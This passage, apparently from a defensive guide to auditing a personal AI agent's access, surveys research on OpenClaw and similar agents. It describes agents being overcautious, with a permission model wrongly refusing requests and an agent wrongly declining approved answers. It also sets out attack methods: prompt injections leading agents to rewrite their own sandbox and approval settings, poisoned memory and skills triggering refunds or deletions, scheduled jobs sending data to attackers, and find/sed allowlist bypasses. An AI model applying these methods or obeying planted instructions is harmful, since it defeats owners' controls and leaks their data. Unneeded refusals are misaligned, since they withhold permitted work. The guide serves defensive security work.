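| Data | Access | When | Where the contents may go | Copies to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current job folder | Read and write | Always | The same folder, open to one client | Transcripts, sandbox folder |
| Work mailbox | Read | One conversation per task | A reply in that conversation | Transcripts, memory notes |
| Passport scan | Read | One booking, after approval | The airline's booking form | Browser uploads, transcripts |
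| Tax returns | None | Never | Nowhere | Old backups the agent can read |

The last column matters because ending the agent's access to a folder doesn't delete existing copies. Besides the sandbox files and transcripts described earlier, an agent may have saved details in its memory, which other conversations may share. The provider can also hold copies. An archive of Google's privacy notice at ConductAtlas includes separate instructions for deleting what Gemini remembers from a connected app, so deleting an email from Gmail may not delete what Gemini remembers from it.

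The risk also depends on the type of account. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* warns that if people with personal accounts share their mail or files with the Gemini app, Google may use that data to train its models. *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that a casual question can lead Gemini to fetch a whole email, which human reviewers may then see, and that business contracts rule this out. This is a single blog post based on another person's code repository, so an owner should check the current terms. The surveyor should note which type of account holds the clients' files.

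### Letting software decide what an agent may read

The drawback of granting access per task is that somebody has to approve each request. An agent may need a dozen pieces of information to book one trip, and people who see a dozen prompts tend to stop reading them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (November 2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether software could learn a person's preferences and answer the requests for them.

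They asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests for permission to share data, in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. Five of the requests included data that the task did not need, and participants saw a warning that this might happen.

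The researchers then built a system to predict the answers. A language model received each person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second method, similar to the one shops use to recommend products, added predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The researchers tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using only requests it had not seen in training.

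The model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but a program that always said yes would have scored 69.3%, because participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the cases. For new users with no earlier decisions, the model's accuracy was only 66.9%. It rose to 77.7% once the model had the person's answers to between one and four requests.

The model wrongly refused 14.8% of the requests that people wanted to allow, which is a nuisance, but they can overrule a refusal. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests they wanted to refuse, which is more serious because the disclosures could not have been undone if the data had been real. The wrongly granted requests amount to about 350 disclosures, or nearly two per participant in an 18-minute survey.

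The model can leave harder cases to the user. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest, which would still spare users about a quarter of the prompts.

Results for files were weaker. Accuracy for requests involving cloud storage was 76.4%, and the model refused 31.4% of the requests that people would have allowed. Wrongly refusing a request is better here than wrongly allowing one, but an owner who often has to overrule the software may switch it off.

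The test also left out the answers most relevant to access per task, because it included only "always" and "never", which together made up about 45% of responses on average. When travel requests involved cloud storage, usually passport scans and visa records, 17.8% of answers were "always share" and 56.3% allowed sharing once. Many participants evidently wanted the agent to have these files for one booking and then ask again, which a model that predicts permanent answers doesn't support.

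The model also learns from people's choices, and people share too much. In the study, participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when the agent presented it as necessary. A model that predicted those answers perfectly would score 100% and still share the unnecessary data. Participants were also answering about imaginary files and had just been asked about privacy, so people may be less careful with real choices. An owner could reasonably let such a model handle requests for film preferences, but for passports and medical records it should only be able to refuse a request or pass it to a person.

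### Sensitivity labels

Many organisations already mark files as public, internal or confidential, and could let the agent read everything below a certain label. This works well for a passport scan, which is plainly sensitive and stays in one place, but less well for ordinary correspondence. Few people would have marked Danny's emails about returning shoes as confidential, yet Jarvis gave away Danny's bank details by quoting those emails.

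A label also leaves out the purpose of a request. An airline may need a passport number that a restaurant does not, although the number is equally sensitive. Permission therefore has to depend on the task and the recipient as well as the file.

Better labelling could fix some of this, but it can't stop pieces of information from revealing more when combined. Jin and colleagues describe a user who separately asks an agent to schedule a doctor's visit, remember food preferences for an event and draft messages in a certain tone. Each request reveals little, but together the stored results form a record of the person's health, habits and social life. Even the times and addresses on emails can reveal a relationship or a regular absence.

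Suppose an employee blocks out every Tuesday at two in her calendar. Her expenses include parking on a street with a cancer clinic, and she has emailed a colleague to ask for cover "until the treatment finishes". Each item could reasonably be labeled "internal". Under a common rule, a summary takes the highest label among its sources, so a summary of all three would also be labeled "internal", even though it reveals that she probably has cancer.

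Nobody can label every combination of files in advance. A set of 200 files needs only 200 individual labels but contains 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, and this example combined three items. Such combinations existed before agents, but someone had to make an effort to find them. An agent asked to "summarise what Priya has been doing lately" could combine the items in seconds without anyone meaning to pry.

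Labels are still useful for keeping the most sensitive files away from an agent. For the rest, the owner can limit how many sources the agent uses in one task. The surveyor's agent can answer a client's question from the job folder and one email conversation, and doesn't need to search the calendar and expenses. This reduces the number of combinations without anyone having to predict which of them will be revealing.

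### The five questions for private files

1. Which property matters most? Confidentiality, for most personal files. Integrity may matter more for a contract or a set of accounts, where a changed figure could cost more than a leak. Availability is the easiest to protect, because the owner can keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

2. Can a loss be undone? With a backup, yes, unless the loss is a disclosure. Some disclosures do become less harmful with time. A rival gains little from a bid price after the contract has gone to someone else, and a bank can change an account number. A diagnosis or a private letter may stay sensitive for life.

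3. Can access be withdrawn? The owner can disconnect a folder, which stops the agent from opening it again. Transcripts, memory notes, backups and the provider's copies need separate deletion, and people who received the contents keep them.

4. Who can alter the asset? The owner, anyone with editing rights and any agent with write access, which brings in the people who can steer that agent. In a shared folder, a collaborator can also add a document containing instructions, so the same folder may be both something to protect and a source of attacks.

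5. Does the agent need the file itself, or only the effect of using it? It usually needs some of the contents, but often much less than the whole file. To arrange a meeting, it needs to know when the owner is free, and a calendar program can tell it that without revealing who the other appointments are with. A separate program could check that a passport is valid for another six months and answer yes or no. An agent that reviews a contract has to read all of it, and for that hour the owner can disconnect the web browser and outgoing mail.

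## Host access: an agent that could change its own settings

If an owner disconnects the browser while an agent reviews a contract, an agent with host access may be able to reconnect it, because the setting that controls the browser is in a file on the machine where the agent runs. If the agent can only open files in one folder, the owner can reasonably assume that it can't reconnect the browser.

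Host access can therefore expose most of the other asset classes at once. It lets the agent reach the machine's private files, stored keys and logs, as well as the allowlists, sandbox settings and approval rules that are supposed to limit it. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in July 2026, when it turned out that its own agents could reach evaluation settings and private grading code.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw typically runs with all the privileges of the user who started it, and the agent can access its own program files. The researchers point out that malicious text in a web page or photo could in theory lead the agent to switch off its security features one after another. They attribute this risk to letting an agent act as the user, so patching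 a particular bug wouldn't remove it. If the user can run administrator commands without a password, a hijacked session could also change the machine's passwords.

### The May 2026 advisory

OpenClaw had a check against agents changing their own limits. An agent working for the owner could edit the settings with a tool called `gateway`, but the tool blocked changes to protected ones. The developers maintained the list of protected settings, called a denylist, by hand.

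OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory from 25 April, describes the first gap. The denylist left out the sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins, the gateway's login and encryption settings, and several other settings, so a prompt injection could lead the model to change any of them permanently. In version 2026.4.20, the developers added the missing settings to the denylist and extended the check to settings for individual agents.

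The longer list was still incomplete. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May, explains that the number of settings had outgrown the denylist. Before version 2026.4.23, a model could still change the operator's rules and settings that affected how commands ran, where the gateway forwarded credentials and how it connected to the network. These changes could survive a restart. Judging by the version numbers, the second fix came three days after the first.

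This time the developers replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent could change a few prompt and model settings and the rules on when it responds to a mention in a group, and the tool rejected any other change.

GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) gives the May flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10, while the April one scored 6.0. The scores come from different versions of the rating system, so the gap doesn't mean much by itself. The April score also assumes no loss of confidentiality, while the May score assumes a high one. The May assumption seems more realistic to me, because an agent that can turn off its sandbox can probably read files it couldn't read before.

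### Lists of forbidden and permitted items

Suppose a program has 200 settings, of which 50 are dangerous for an agent to change. One developer writes a denylist of those 50, and another writes an allowlist of ten harmless settings. The next release adds 20 settings, five of them dangerous, and nobody updates either list.

| | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| New dangerous settings the agent can change | 5 | 0 |
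| New harmless settings the agent can't change | 0 | 15 |

The allowlist results in more mistakes, but they are less harmful and easier to find. Someone whose agent can't change a harmless setting will probably complain, whereas a dangerous setting left open causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

An inventory can go out of date in the same way. If an entry reads "the agent may change anything except these settings", a software update can make it wrong. The entry should instead list what the agent may change and forbid everything else. The same applies to the folders the agent may open and the devices it may control.

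An allowlist of commands is safe only if every command on it is safe. Eykholt and colleagues tested a company's assistant for fixing bugs in GitHub projects. The assistant could run only approved commands, including `find`, which searches for files, and `sed`, which edits text. The developers had banned the `-exec` option of `find` because it starts other programs, but they had missed `-ok`, which does the same after a confirmation that the attacker can supply automatically. `sed` can also start other programs through a little-known feature. The testers were able to run whatever they wanted on the company's servers.

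OpenClaw's check also covered only changes made through the `gateway` tool. An agent with an unsandboxed command line can usually edit `openclaw.json` directly. The May flaw therefore probably mattered most to owners who had denied their agent a command line and general file access but let it use that tool.

OpenClaw has since changed the design again. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the `gateway` tool can no longer write settings. The agent has to request a change through a separate tool, which translates the request into one of a fixed set of operations. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* adds that permitted changes take effect without a prompt in sessions with "Full Access", while changes in restricted sessions need a person's approval. A model can't approve an increase in its own permissions.

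According to an earlier page on OpenClaw's setup tool, the tool could change nearly any setting that a user can, except those on a short denylist covering logins, secrets and model routing, and every change needed approval. If the denylist still works this way, an owner who chooses Full Access gives up approval, the main protection for all the other settings. The owner can restore it by setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false`, and the inventory should record that value.

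### Instructions, memory and skills as assets

Some files control an agent even though they don't look like settings. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies three kinds that OpenClaw keeps between sessions: instructions (including `AGENTS.md`, `USER.md` and `SOUL.md`, which sets the agent's persona), memory (`MEMORY.md`) and skills. The agent updates some of these files itself as it learns, so an attacker who influences one update can affect later sessions.

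The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. They wrote 12 scenarios, six involving leaks, such as emailing out a passport scan, and six involving actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting email.

Each model went through 88 tests. Twelve used unaltered files, and the other 76 included a malicious change: 24 to memory or the current conversation, 26 to instructions and 26 to skills. Most attacks took two sessions. In one attack, the first message told the agent to record that its owner had a habit of issuing refunds, which was false. In a later session, a request for "the usual refund pass" led the agent to refund a batch of payments. Without the false note, it had asked for confirmation first.

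An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| What the attacker changed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Memory | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 44.2 | 74.4 |
| Instructions | 85.4 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
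| Skills | 88.5 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 68.3 |

Opus resisted best, but its result for skills combines two very different figures. It followed written instructions in a skill's description 3.3% of the time, while attacks placed in a script succeeded every time. The agent ran the scripts without reading them, and a more careful model doesn't help unless it reads the code. One of these skills looked up an internet address as described while deleting the agent's whole workspace in the background.

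The researchers tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. The best was a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with serious consequences. It cut the attack success rate to 9.2% for altered instructions and 17.5% for altered memory, but malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The skill also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When it was only installed, the agent didn't use it on its own, and the three rates stayed between 71.7% and 83.1%. An agent listed in an inventory as having a security skill installed could therefore have almost no protection.

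### Protecting the files from the agent

In another test, Wang and colleagues added a rule to `AGENTS.md` that required the agent to show the user any change to the instruction and memory files that could affect later sessions, and to wait for approval before making it. The share of malicious changes that got into the files fell from 87% to 5%. The share of legitimate changes, such as a note of the shop's real refund policy, fell from 100% to about 6%. With Sonnet 4.5, a higher share of malicious changes (16.8%) than of legitimate ones (13.2%) got through.

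The researchers conclude that owners face a trade-off between an agent that learns and one that is safe. I think the test makes the trade-off look worse than it is. The rule told the agent to wait for a yes, and the researchers don't mention anyone giving one. Some of the "blocked" updates may have been waiting for an answer. In that case, the owner would have to answer a prompt for each change, which is annoying but doesn't stop the agent from learning. The harder problem is whether the owner would spot a false refund habit in the proposed text.

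The rule was also only a request to the model. An owner can protect the files more firmly by making them read-only for the agent's account in the operating system. On Linux and macOS the folder needs protection too, since a program that can write to a folder can usually replace a read-only file inside it. Locking `AGENTS.md` and `SOUL.md` causes little inconvenience because they rarely need to change. Locking `MEMORY.md` would stop the agent from saving long-term notes there, so an owner might prefer to review that file regularly instead.

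Newer models have replaced all four that the researchers tested, so the percentages don't describe a current installation. The test also gave the attacker a strong position, because the malicious requests arrived over Telegram as if from the user, and an agent has little reason to refuse its owner's request to write something down.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes that criticism and tests a weaker attacker, who can only plant text in sources such as web pages, emails and files. The tests used 330 automatically generated cases on seven agent systems. With OpenClaw, 65.7% of attempts to alter the agent's instructions, memory or skills succeeded. When the researchers planted malicious content directly in the instructions, memory or skills, it led to harm in 69.2% of cases.

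These results don't show whether newer models do better, because three of the four models were the same as in the earlier study and the fourth was DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rates for OpenClaw are probably also too high as an estimate for attacks in general, because Li and colleagues kept a generated case only if the attack had already worked in a trial run using OpenClaw with DeepSeek. Only about a fifth of the generated attempts to alter files passed this stage.

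The comparison between files is more useful for an inventory. On OpenClaw, `SOUL.md` was the easiest to alter, with 71.1% of attempts succeeding, and malicious text in `AGENTS.md` was the most likely to cause harm, at 77.8%, so each file deserves its own row. The comparison between systems shows that extra safety can make an agent less useful. SeClaw, which its developers designed for security, let through only 13% of the attempts to alter files, but it completed 52.8% of the users' ordinary tasks in those tests, against 78.5% for OpenClaw.

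### Three levels of host access

"Has host access" is too vague for an inventory entry. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) defines three configuration profiles for OpenClaw and similar agents. It also describes four attacks in which a stranger's text stays on the machine and causes harm later. The last column shows which profile each attack needs.

| Profile | What the agent has | Attacks that become possible |
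|---|---|---|
| P0 | The gateway, with no skills, command line or file access | None of the four |
| P1 | Main session on the host, memory, workspace skills, confirmation the first time it uses each tool | A saved email later leads the agent to send private data out |
| P2 | P1 plus scheduled jobs, outbound network access, third-party skills, and sandboxes that can write to the workspace | A job that reports to a stranger, a harmful skill from a group chat, an altered startup file |

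The scheduled job shows how an owner can authorise an attack without knowing it. An attacker sends an email with a tip about a "daily health-check" and a web address, and the agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds the note and creates a job that sends its results to the attacker's web address every day. OpenClaw allows this because the request came from the owner.

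Maloyan and Namiot tested the last step by giving a model the saved note, OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content and the owner's request. The model produced a job containing the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts, and in seven of ten attempts in a two-stage version. These were small tests on a single unnamed model, not attacks on a running installation, but they suggest that the warning alone offers little protection.

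The group chat attack depends on the `workspaceAccess` setting. By default it is `none`, and a sandboxed session can't access the agent's workspace. If it is set to `rw`, the session can write to the workspace, so a stranger in a group chat could get the sandboxed agent to add a harmful skill to the folder from which the owner's unsandboxed session loads its skills. The harmful code would then run outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox had worked as designed.

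The profiles are a good starting point, but a label like "P1" can't replace a record of the actual settings. Maloyan and Namiot treat P1 as the baseline and include a confirmation for each new tool, whereas under OpenClaw's trust model, commands run on the host without approval prompts by default. An owner who wrote down "P1" could be relying on prompts that never appear. The profiles also don't cover administrator rights or the other computers an agent can control, so each needs its own line.

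### Approvals, sandboxes, separate users and separate machines

Owners can limit host access in four main ways, and each leaves something exposed.

| Protection | What it limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Which commands run | Everything an approved command can reach |
| Sandbox | What the agent's tools can reach | The gateway, plugins and any shared folders |
| Separate system user | Access to the owner's own files | Settings that belong to the agent's account |
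| Separate machine | Access to the owner's computer | Connected accounts and paired devices |

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes permission modes, which control whether the agent asks before it acts, from sandboxes, which control what the action can reach. A permission prompt doesn't protect an owner who approves a harmful command by mistake.

OpenClaw describes its approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends, and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong boundaries. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, an approval applies to an exact command, folder and environment, and to the contents of the files the command names. If any of these change before the command runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. But it doesn't track everything a program may load. For example, if an approved script that prints a monthly report loads a second file to format the page,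 someone who alters that file could change what the script does.

The approvals need protection because OpenClaw stores them in `~/.openclaw/exec-approvals.json` on the machine where the commands run. Blocking individual tools has a similar weakness. If an owner blocks the file-writing tool but allows the command line, the agent can still write files with a command.

Tests by Eykholt and colleagues show that a person can approve an agent's work without seeing the instructions it will follow. The developers of the GitHub assistant believed that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant consented to everything it then did. The testers hid instructions in a report, inside a link with no visible text. The person who applied the tag saw an ordinary report, while the assistant read the raw text and followed the instructions. Asking for approval more often wouldn't have helped a reviewer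 who couldn't see what the assistant was reading.

A sandbox limits an agent's access even if nobody notices what the agent is doing. OpenClaw's Docker sandbox starts with no network access and doesn't inherit the host's environment variables, so keys stored in those variables aren't exposed to it. OpenClaw also won't share certain folders with the sandbox, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It still describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". The gateway and its plugins run in a single process on the host. Any other folder the owner shares is as exposed as it would be without the sandbox, and "elevated" commands bypass the sandbox.

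Badly configured containers can offer much less protection than this. The testers connected from inside the GitHub assistant's container to their own server, and found that the container could read cloud storage holding copies of other projects. They also tested a platform on which customers build their own agents. Its container put no limits on outbound connections and held internal certificates, and files from one session remained in later ones, where another customer might find them. The model on that platform identified the code for opening a remote connection as possibly unsafe but still ran it.

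Both tests took place in 2025, on two products from unnamed developers, so they don't show how common these faults are. They do suggest that "runs in a container" isn't enough for an inventory entry. The entry should record which folders the container shares, whether it can reach the network, which keys it holds and when its storage is wiped.

A separate system user is easy to set up and keeps the agent out of the owner's home folder if the file permissions are right and the new account has no administrator rights. It doesn't protect the agent's own settings if the gateway and the agent's commands both run under that account, because the account can edit `openclaw.json`. To protect the settings, the owner would also need a sandbox or some other way of running the commands under a different account from the gateway.

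Running the agent on a separate machine gives the owner's computer the strongest protection. OpenClaw can also run just the tools on a remote machine, which keeps the gateway's settings away from the agent's commands. But the six agents that strangers manipulated over Discord had their own virtual machines, and this did not protect the mail they could read. The owner can also undo the separation without noticing, by pairing their Mac with the gateway and enabling remote commands. Anyone who can steer the agent may then be able to run commands on the Mac.

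For most owners, I would start with a separate user and a sandbox for every session, then add approvals for the few actions that must happen outside the sandbox. For an agent that reads text from strangers, OpenClaw also advises blocking the `gateway` and `cron` tools, which would stop the agent from scheduling the false health check. The command `openclaw security audit` reports loose file permissions and overly permissive approval rules. Its `--fix` option repairs only a few of these problems, and OpenClaw doesn't list turning on a sandbox among the repairs.

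### What to record

The inventory needs a row for each thing that controls the agent, as well as for the things the agent might steal or damage.

| Item | What a bad change could do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Turn off the sandbox or admit a stranger | Which accounts can write to it; value of `autoApproveChanges` |
| `exec-approvals.json` | Let a harmful command run without a prompt | Which accounts can write to it; date of last review |
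| `AGENTS.md`, `SOUL.md` | Redirect the agent in every later session | Whether the agent can write to them; a clean copy |
| `MEMORY.md` | Make a harmful request look routine | Date of last review |
| Skills and plugins | Run code that the model never reads | Source, version, whether it runs in the sandbox |
| Scheduled jobs | Send data out after the conversation ends | Purpose, destination, who asked for it |
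| Shell startup files | Run a command whenever the owner opens a terminal | Whether the agent can write to them |
| Paired computers | Extend host access to a second machine | Whether remote commands are on |

The startup files are easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with OpenClaw. In one of Maloyan and Namiot's scenarios, the owner asks the agent to follow an online guide to setting up a terminal, and the guide includes a harmful line to add to `.zshrc`. Once added, the line runs whenever the owner opens a terminal, even after the owner removes the agent.

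### The five questions for host access

1. Which property matters most? Integrity, above all for the settings and instructions. An attacker who can change those can often get at the files and keys too. On a machine that does nothing except run the agent, the owner could reasonably worry less about availability, since a new machine can take over.

2. Can a loss be undone? An owner can restore a changed setting if they notice it. OpenClaw keeps a history of changes to its settings, including edits made by hand, but records only which settings changed and not their values, so the owner also needs a backup. If an attacker has been able to run any command, nobody can be sure of finding every change, and the safest course is to rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

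3. Can access be withdrawn? The owner can stop the gateway or put a session in read-only mode. According to OpenClaw, a change of permissions doesn't reverse anything that commands have already done. The owner still has to look for altered startup files, extra accounts and copied keys.

4. Who can alter the asset? The owner, the machine's administrators, and every program that runs under the agent's account, including plugins and skill scripts. If the agent works outside a sandbox, the answer also includes anyone whose text it reads.

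5. Does the agent need host access itself, or only the effect of using it? Usually the effect. An agent that sorts photographs needs one folder and a way to move files. A coding agent does need a command line, but it can work on a copy of the project in a container that the owner deletes afterwards. An agent that looks after a server has to change the server itself. There the owner can allow a short list of specific operations, such as restarting the web server, and keep the backups somewhere the agent can't log in.

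## Recipient trust: a personal agent that serves private and group chats

An agent that can send messages can do harm even without a command line, a browser or access to its own settings, simply by telling one person something that another person said in confidence.

Recipient trust has two parts. The first is the record of who may receive what. People mostly keep this record in their heads. They know which friend has heard about the divorce and which client hasn't seen the new prices. An agent needs the record in a form that software can check. The second part is people's reliance on the agent's messages. A colleague who moves a meeting because the agent asked assumes that the owner authorized the request.

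An owner can invite this reliance without meaning to. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the agent "lives" on the owner's messaging accounts, and WhatsApp has no separate user for it. If the owner connects their own number, the agent's messages arrive under the owner's name, and friends may not realise a program wrote them. By default, the agent replies in a group only when someone mentions it, but OpenClaw can store messages between mentions as context.

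### Labelling memories with their audience

*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a rule for the first half. Each item in the agent's memory is stored with its audience, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. Before each call to the model, software gets the list of people who can see the current conversation from the chat service. It allows an item into the model's input only if all of those people are in the item's audience.

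For a conversation turn C with current viewers V(C), and a memory item m with audience Aud(m), the condition is:

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. The audience of a public item is everyone. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes that everyone is, so it allows only public items through.

Suppose Ruth owns the agent and has two friends, Ben and Carla. The agent takes part in a group chat with all three and in a private chat between Ruth and Carla. Ben announces a dinner on 14 June in the group chat. Carla says in the private chat that she is leaving her job. The opening hours of Ruth's shop are public.

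| Item | Audience | Group chat: Ruth, Ben, Carla | Private chat: Ruth, Carla | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner date | Ruth, Ben, Carla | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Carla's plan | Ruth, Carla | Excluded | Admitted | Excluded |
| Opening hours | Everyone | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

The rule keeps Carla's plan out of the group because Ben wasn't there when she mentioned it. It still lets the agent remind Carla of the dinner date in private. An agent with a separate memory for each chat would also protect her secret, but it couldn't give her that reminder. Ruth counts as a viewer of every chat because the agent acts for her, so the rule lets the agent share every item with her in a private chat.

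Nobody has to apply these labels by hand, which is an advantage over the sensitivity labels that organisations put on files. The labels also don't depend on an item's content, so if Ben plants a false note in the group chat, he can't widen its audience by writing "share this with all Ruth's customers" in it. The note can still mislead Ruth and Carla, who are both in its audience.

### Checking before the model reads

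Liu argues against the simpler design of letting the model read everything and filtering its answers, because deleting a sentence from an answer doesn't undo the model's exposure to the fact. A reviewer also can't detect that exposure from the answer, since a model can reply acceptably even when its input contains a forbidden fact.

Filters can also miss hints. If the model has read about Carla's plan, it might suggest that the group "celebrate at Carla's office while we still can". A filter looking for a statement that she is leaving would let this through. Ash made a similar mistake when it withheld a stranger's password but announced that there was a secret. In Liu's design, looking up a specific person or thing returns the same "not found" result whether the item is missing or off limits, so the model doesn't learn from the lookup that there is anything to hint at.

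The check works only if every route from memory to the model passes through it. An agent that can open old transcripts with a command-line tool can bypass the check.

### The experiments

Liu first tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, which included attempts to pry, planted memories and contradictory information about who was present. The model's input included every permitted item and no forbidden ones. The software correctly fell back on its rule for uncertain viewers in all 16 cases that required it. Forbidden items got in every time when the check was switched off.

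Liu acknowledges that these results show less than they seem to. The rule excludes forbidden items by definition, and the comparison without the rule was designed to include them. The test shows that the software followed the rule, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would leak in ordinary use.

A follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), measured how much the check reduces useful memory, using 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people. The table gives the share of model inputs that contained a forbidden item, and the share of relevant, permitted items that appeared in the top five search results when eight similar facts about other people competed with them.

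| Memory design | Inputs with a forbidden item | Relevant items in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| No audience check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0% | 74.0% |
| Search first, then drop forbidden items | 0% | 97.2% |
| Audience check before ranking | 0% | 97.2% |

The check improved the agent's memory because other people's facts no longer took up places in the search results. Dropping forbidden items after the search did equally well, but the test had only eight irrelevant items, too few to fill the 20 that the search fetched. In a busy office with 20 similar facts about other people, that method could return nothing.

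The model confused one person's facts with another's in seven of 9,984 answers without the check and in none with it, a difference too small for Liu's planned test to confirm. These counts don't cover cases where the model gives a secret to someone who asks for it, so they don't show that forbidden facts in the input are mostly harmless.

The rule depends on knowing who is in the conversation. Liu also tested four ways of handling seven kinds of faulty identity information, such as missing, outdated or forged details.

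| Response to faulty identity information | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as if it were correct | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Use public items only | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Set new items aside until someone resolves the identity | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Restrict new items to the owner until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

All three cautious options prevented exposure, and the last withheld the least. But they help only when the software detects a problem. If it misidentifies a stranger as Carla with high confidence, it will apply her rule to the stranger. An owner who uses audience labels therefore still needs the gateway to check permanent user IDs.

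### What the rule doesn't cover

The August version gives Ruth no way to share something deliberately. Even if Carla asks her to tell Ben about the job, the agent can't use Carla's original message in a chat with him. The later version adds grants, each of which lets the agent use one item with one exact set of people. Software checks each set separately and never merges them. After Ruth grants the item to herself and Ben, the agent can mention it to Ben in private but not in the group, because neither the original audience nor the grant contains all three people. This is sensible because Carla may be happy for Ben to know but not want to discuss it over dinner. However, the rule lets Ruth make the grant without asking Carla.

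Grants also proved hard to add to existing software. When Liu built the rule into a working agent's memory system, AI reviewers marked 195 of 210 answers correct. In the other 15, the agent wrongly declined to answer, and five of those refusals concerned an item the owner had approved for sharing.

If Dan joins the group later, he isn't in the audience of anything the others said before, so the agent can no longer use those items there, even though Dan may be able to scroll up and read the same messages. Ruth could grant him access to the old items, but a group with hundreds of them would need a quicker method than approving each one. Liu proposes removing people from the stored audiences when they leave the group, but the experiments didn't test this.

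The rule also checks each item separately, so it misses conclusions that someone could draw by combining items, as with Priya's calendar, parking and request for cover. The later version partly fixes this for summaries. If the software can't split a summary up, only people allowed to see every source can see the summary. Ruth and Carla could see a summary of the dinner date and Carla's plan. But if the whole office could see each of Priya's items, the whole office could also see a summary of them.

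The most serious gap is messages to a new address. Ruth, alone with her agent, asks it to email a caterer about the dinner. Because she is the only viewer, everything in memory may enter the model's input, including Carla's plan. The caterer then receives whatever the model writes. The rule therefore restricts memory least in the conversations where an owner gives instructions.

One remedy would be to draft the email in a fresh context that counts the caterer as a viewer. The model would see only public items and whatever Ruth typed into the request, so it couldn't leak anything else. Ruth would have to state the date herself, because the caterer wasn't in the group when Ben announced it. Liu leaves control of outgoing actions to future work and suggests a gateway that releases each action only with a single-use authorisation for its exact details.

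### How OpenClaw divides the problem

In OpenClaw, sender allowlists control who can trigger the agent, and a separate filter, `contextVisibility`, controls what context the agent sees. The filter has three modes. The default, `all`, keeps everything. The `allowlist` mode keeps only text from permitted senders, and `allowlist_quote` also keeps the one message that the requester is explicitly replying to.

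Anthropic's Claude Tag, which answers people in Slack, treats the two decisions as one. If an administrator has barred someone from using it, Anthropic also withholds that person's thread replies from the model. This gives outsiders less chance to influence the agent, but the agent may see only part of the conversation. By default, OpenClaw does let the model see replies from people who aren't allowed to use the agent.

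Neither control does the same job as Liu's rule.

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sender allowlist | Who may ask the agent to act? |
| `contextVisibility` | Whose text may the model read with the request? |
| Audience label | Has everyone who will see the reply already seen this item? |
| Limits on sending | Where may the agent's messages go? |

Filtering by author can keep a stranger's instructions away from the model. It wouldn't protect Carla, because she is a permitted sender and the danger is that Ben will read what she wrote.

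OpenClaw keeps group transcripts separate from private ones by default. But according to *The main session*, OpenClaw loads `MEMORY.md` into every fresh session. If the agent has noted Carla's plan in that file, the note can reach the group.

OpenClaw can also search the agent's other private conversations for relevant material. This feature is on by default in personal set-ups. It turns off when the owner gives each sender a separate session, but the owner can turn it back on. According to OpenClaw, private conversations can supply context to one another, but group chats neither supply nor receive it. If the owner separates Ben's and Carla's sessions and then turns the feature back on, the result is nearly the opposite of Liu's rule. Carla's private news can surface in Ben's private chat, but the feature can't bring the dinner date from the group into Carla's private chat.

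By default, OpenClaw's message tool can also reach other conversations and services, though an owner can restrict it. The default suits a personal agent, since Ruth may well write "tell Ben I'm running late" on Telegram and want the message to reach him on WhatsApp. But it also lets the agent send what it reads in any chat to anyone its accounts can reach.

OpenClaw's defaults used to be stricter. When OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, an entry in its *docs* described sending between services as blocked unless the owner allowed it. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Configuration* still limited the default for reading sessions to the current session and any sessions it had started, but the default now covers the whole gateway. An inventory entry that reads "default" can therefore become wrong after an update.

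### Fixed lists or judgement

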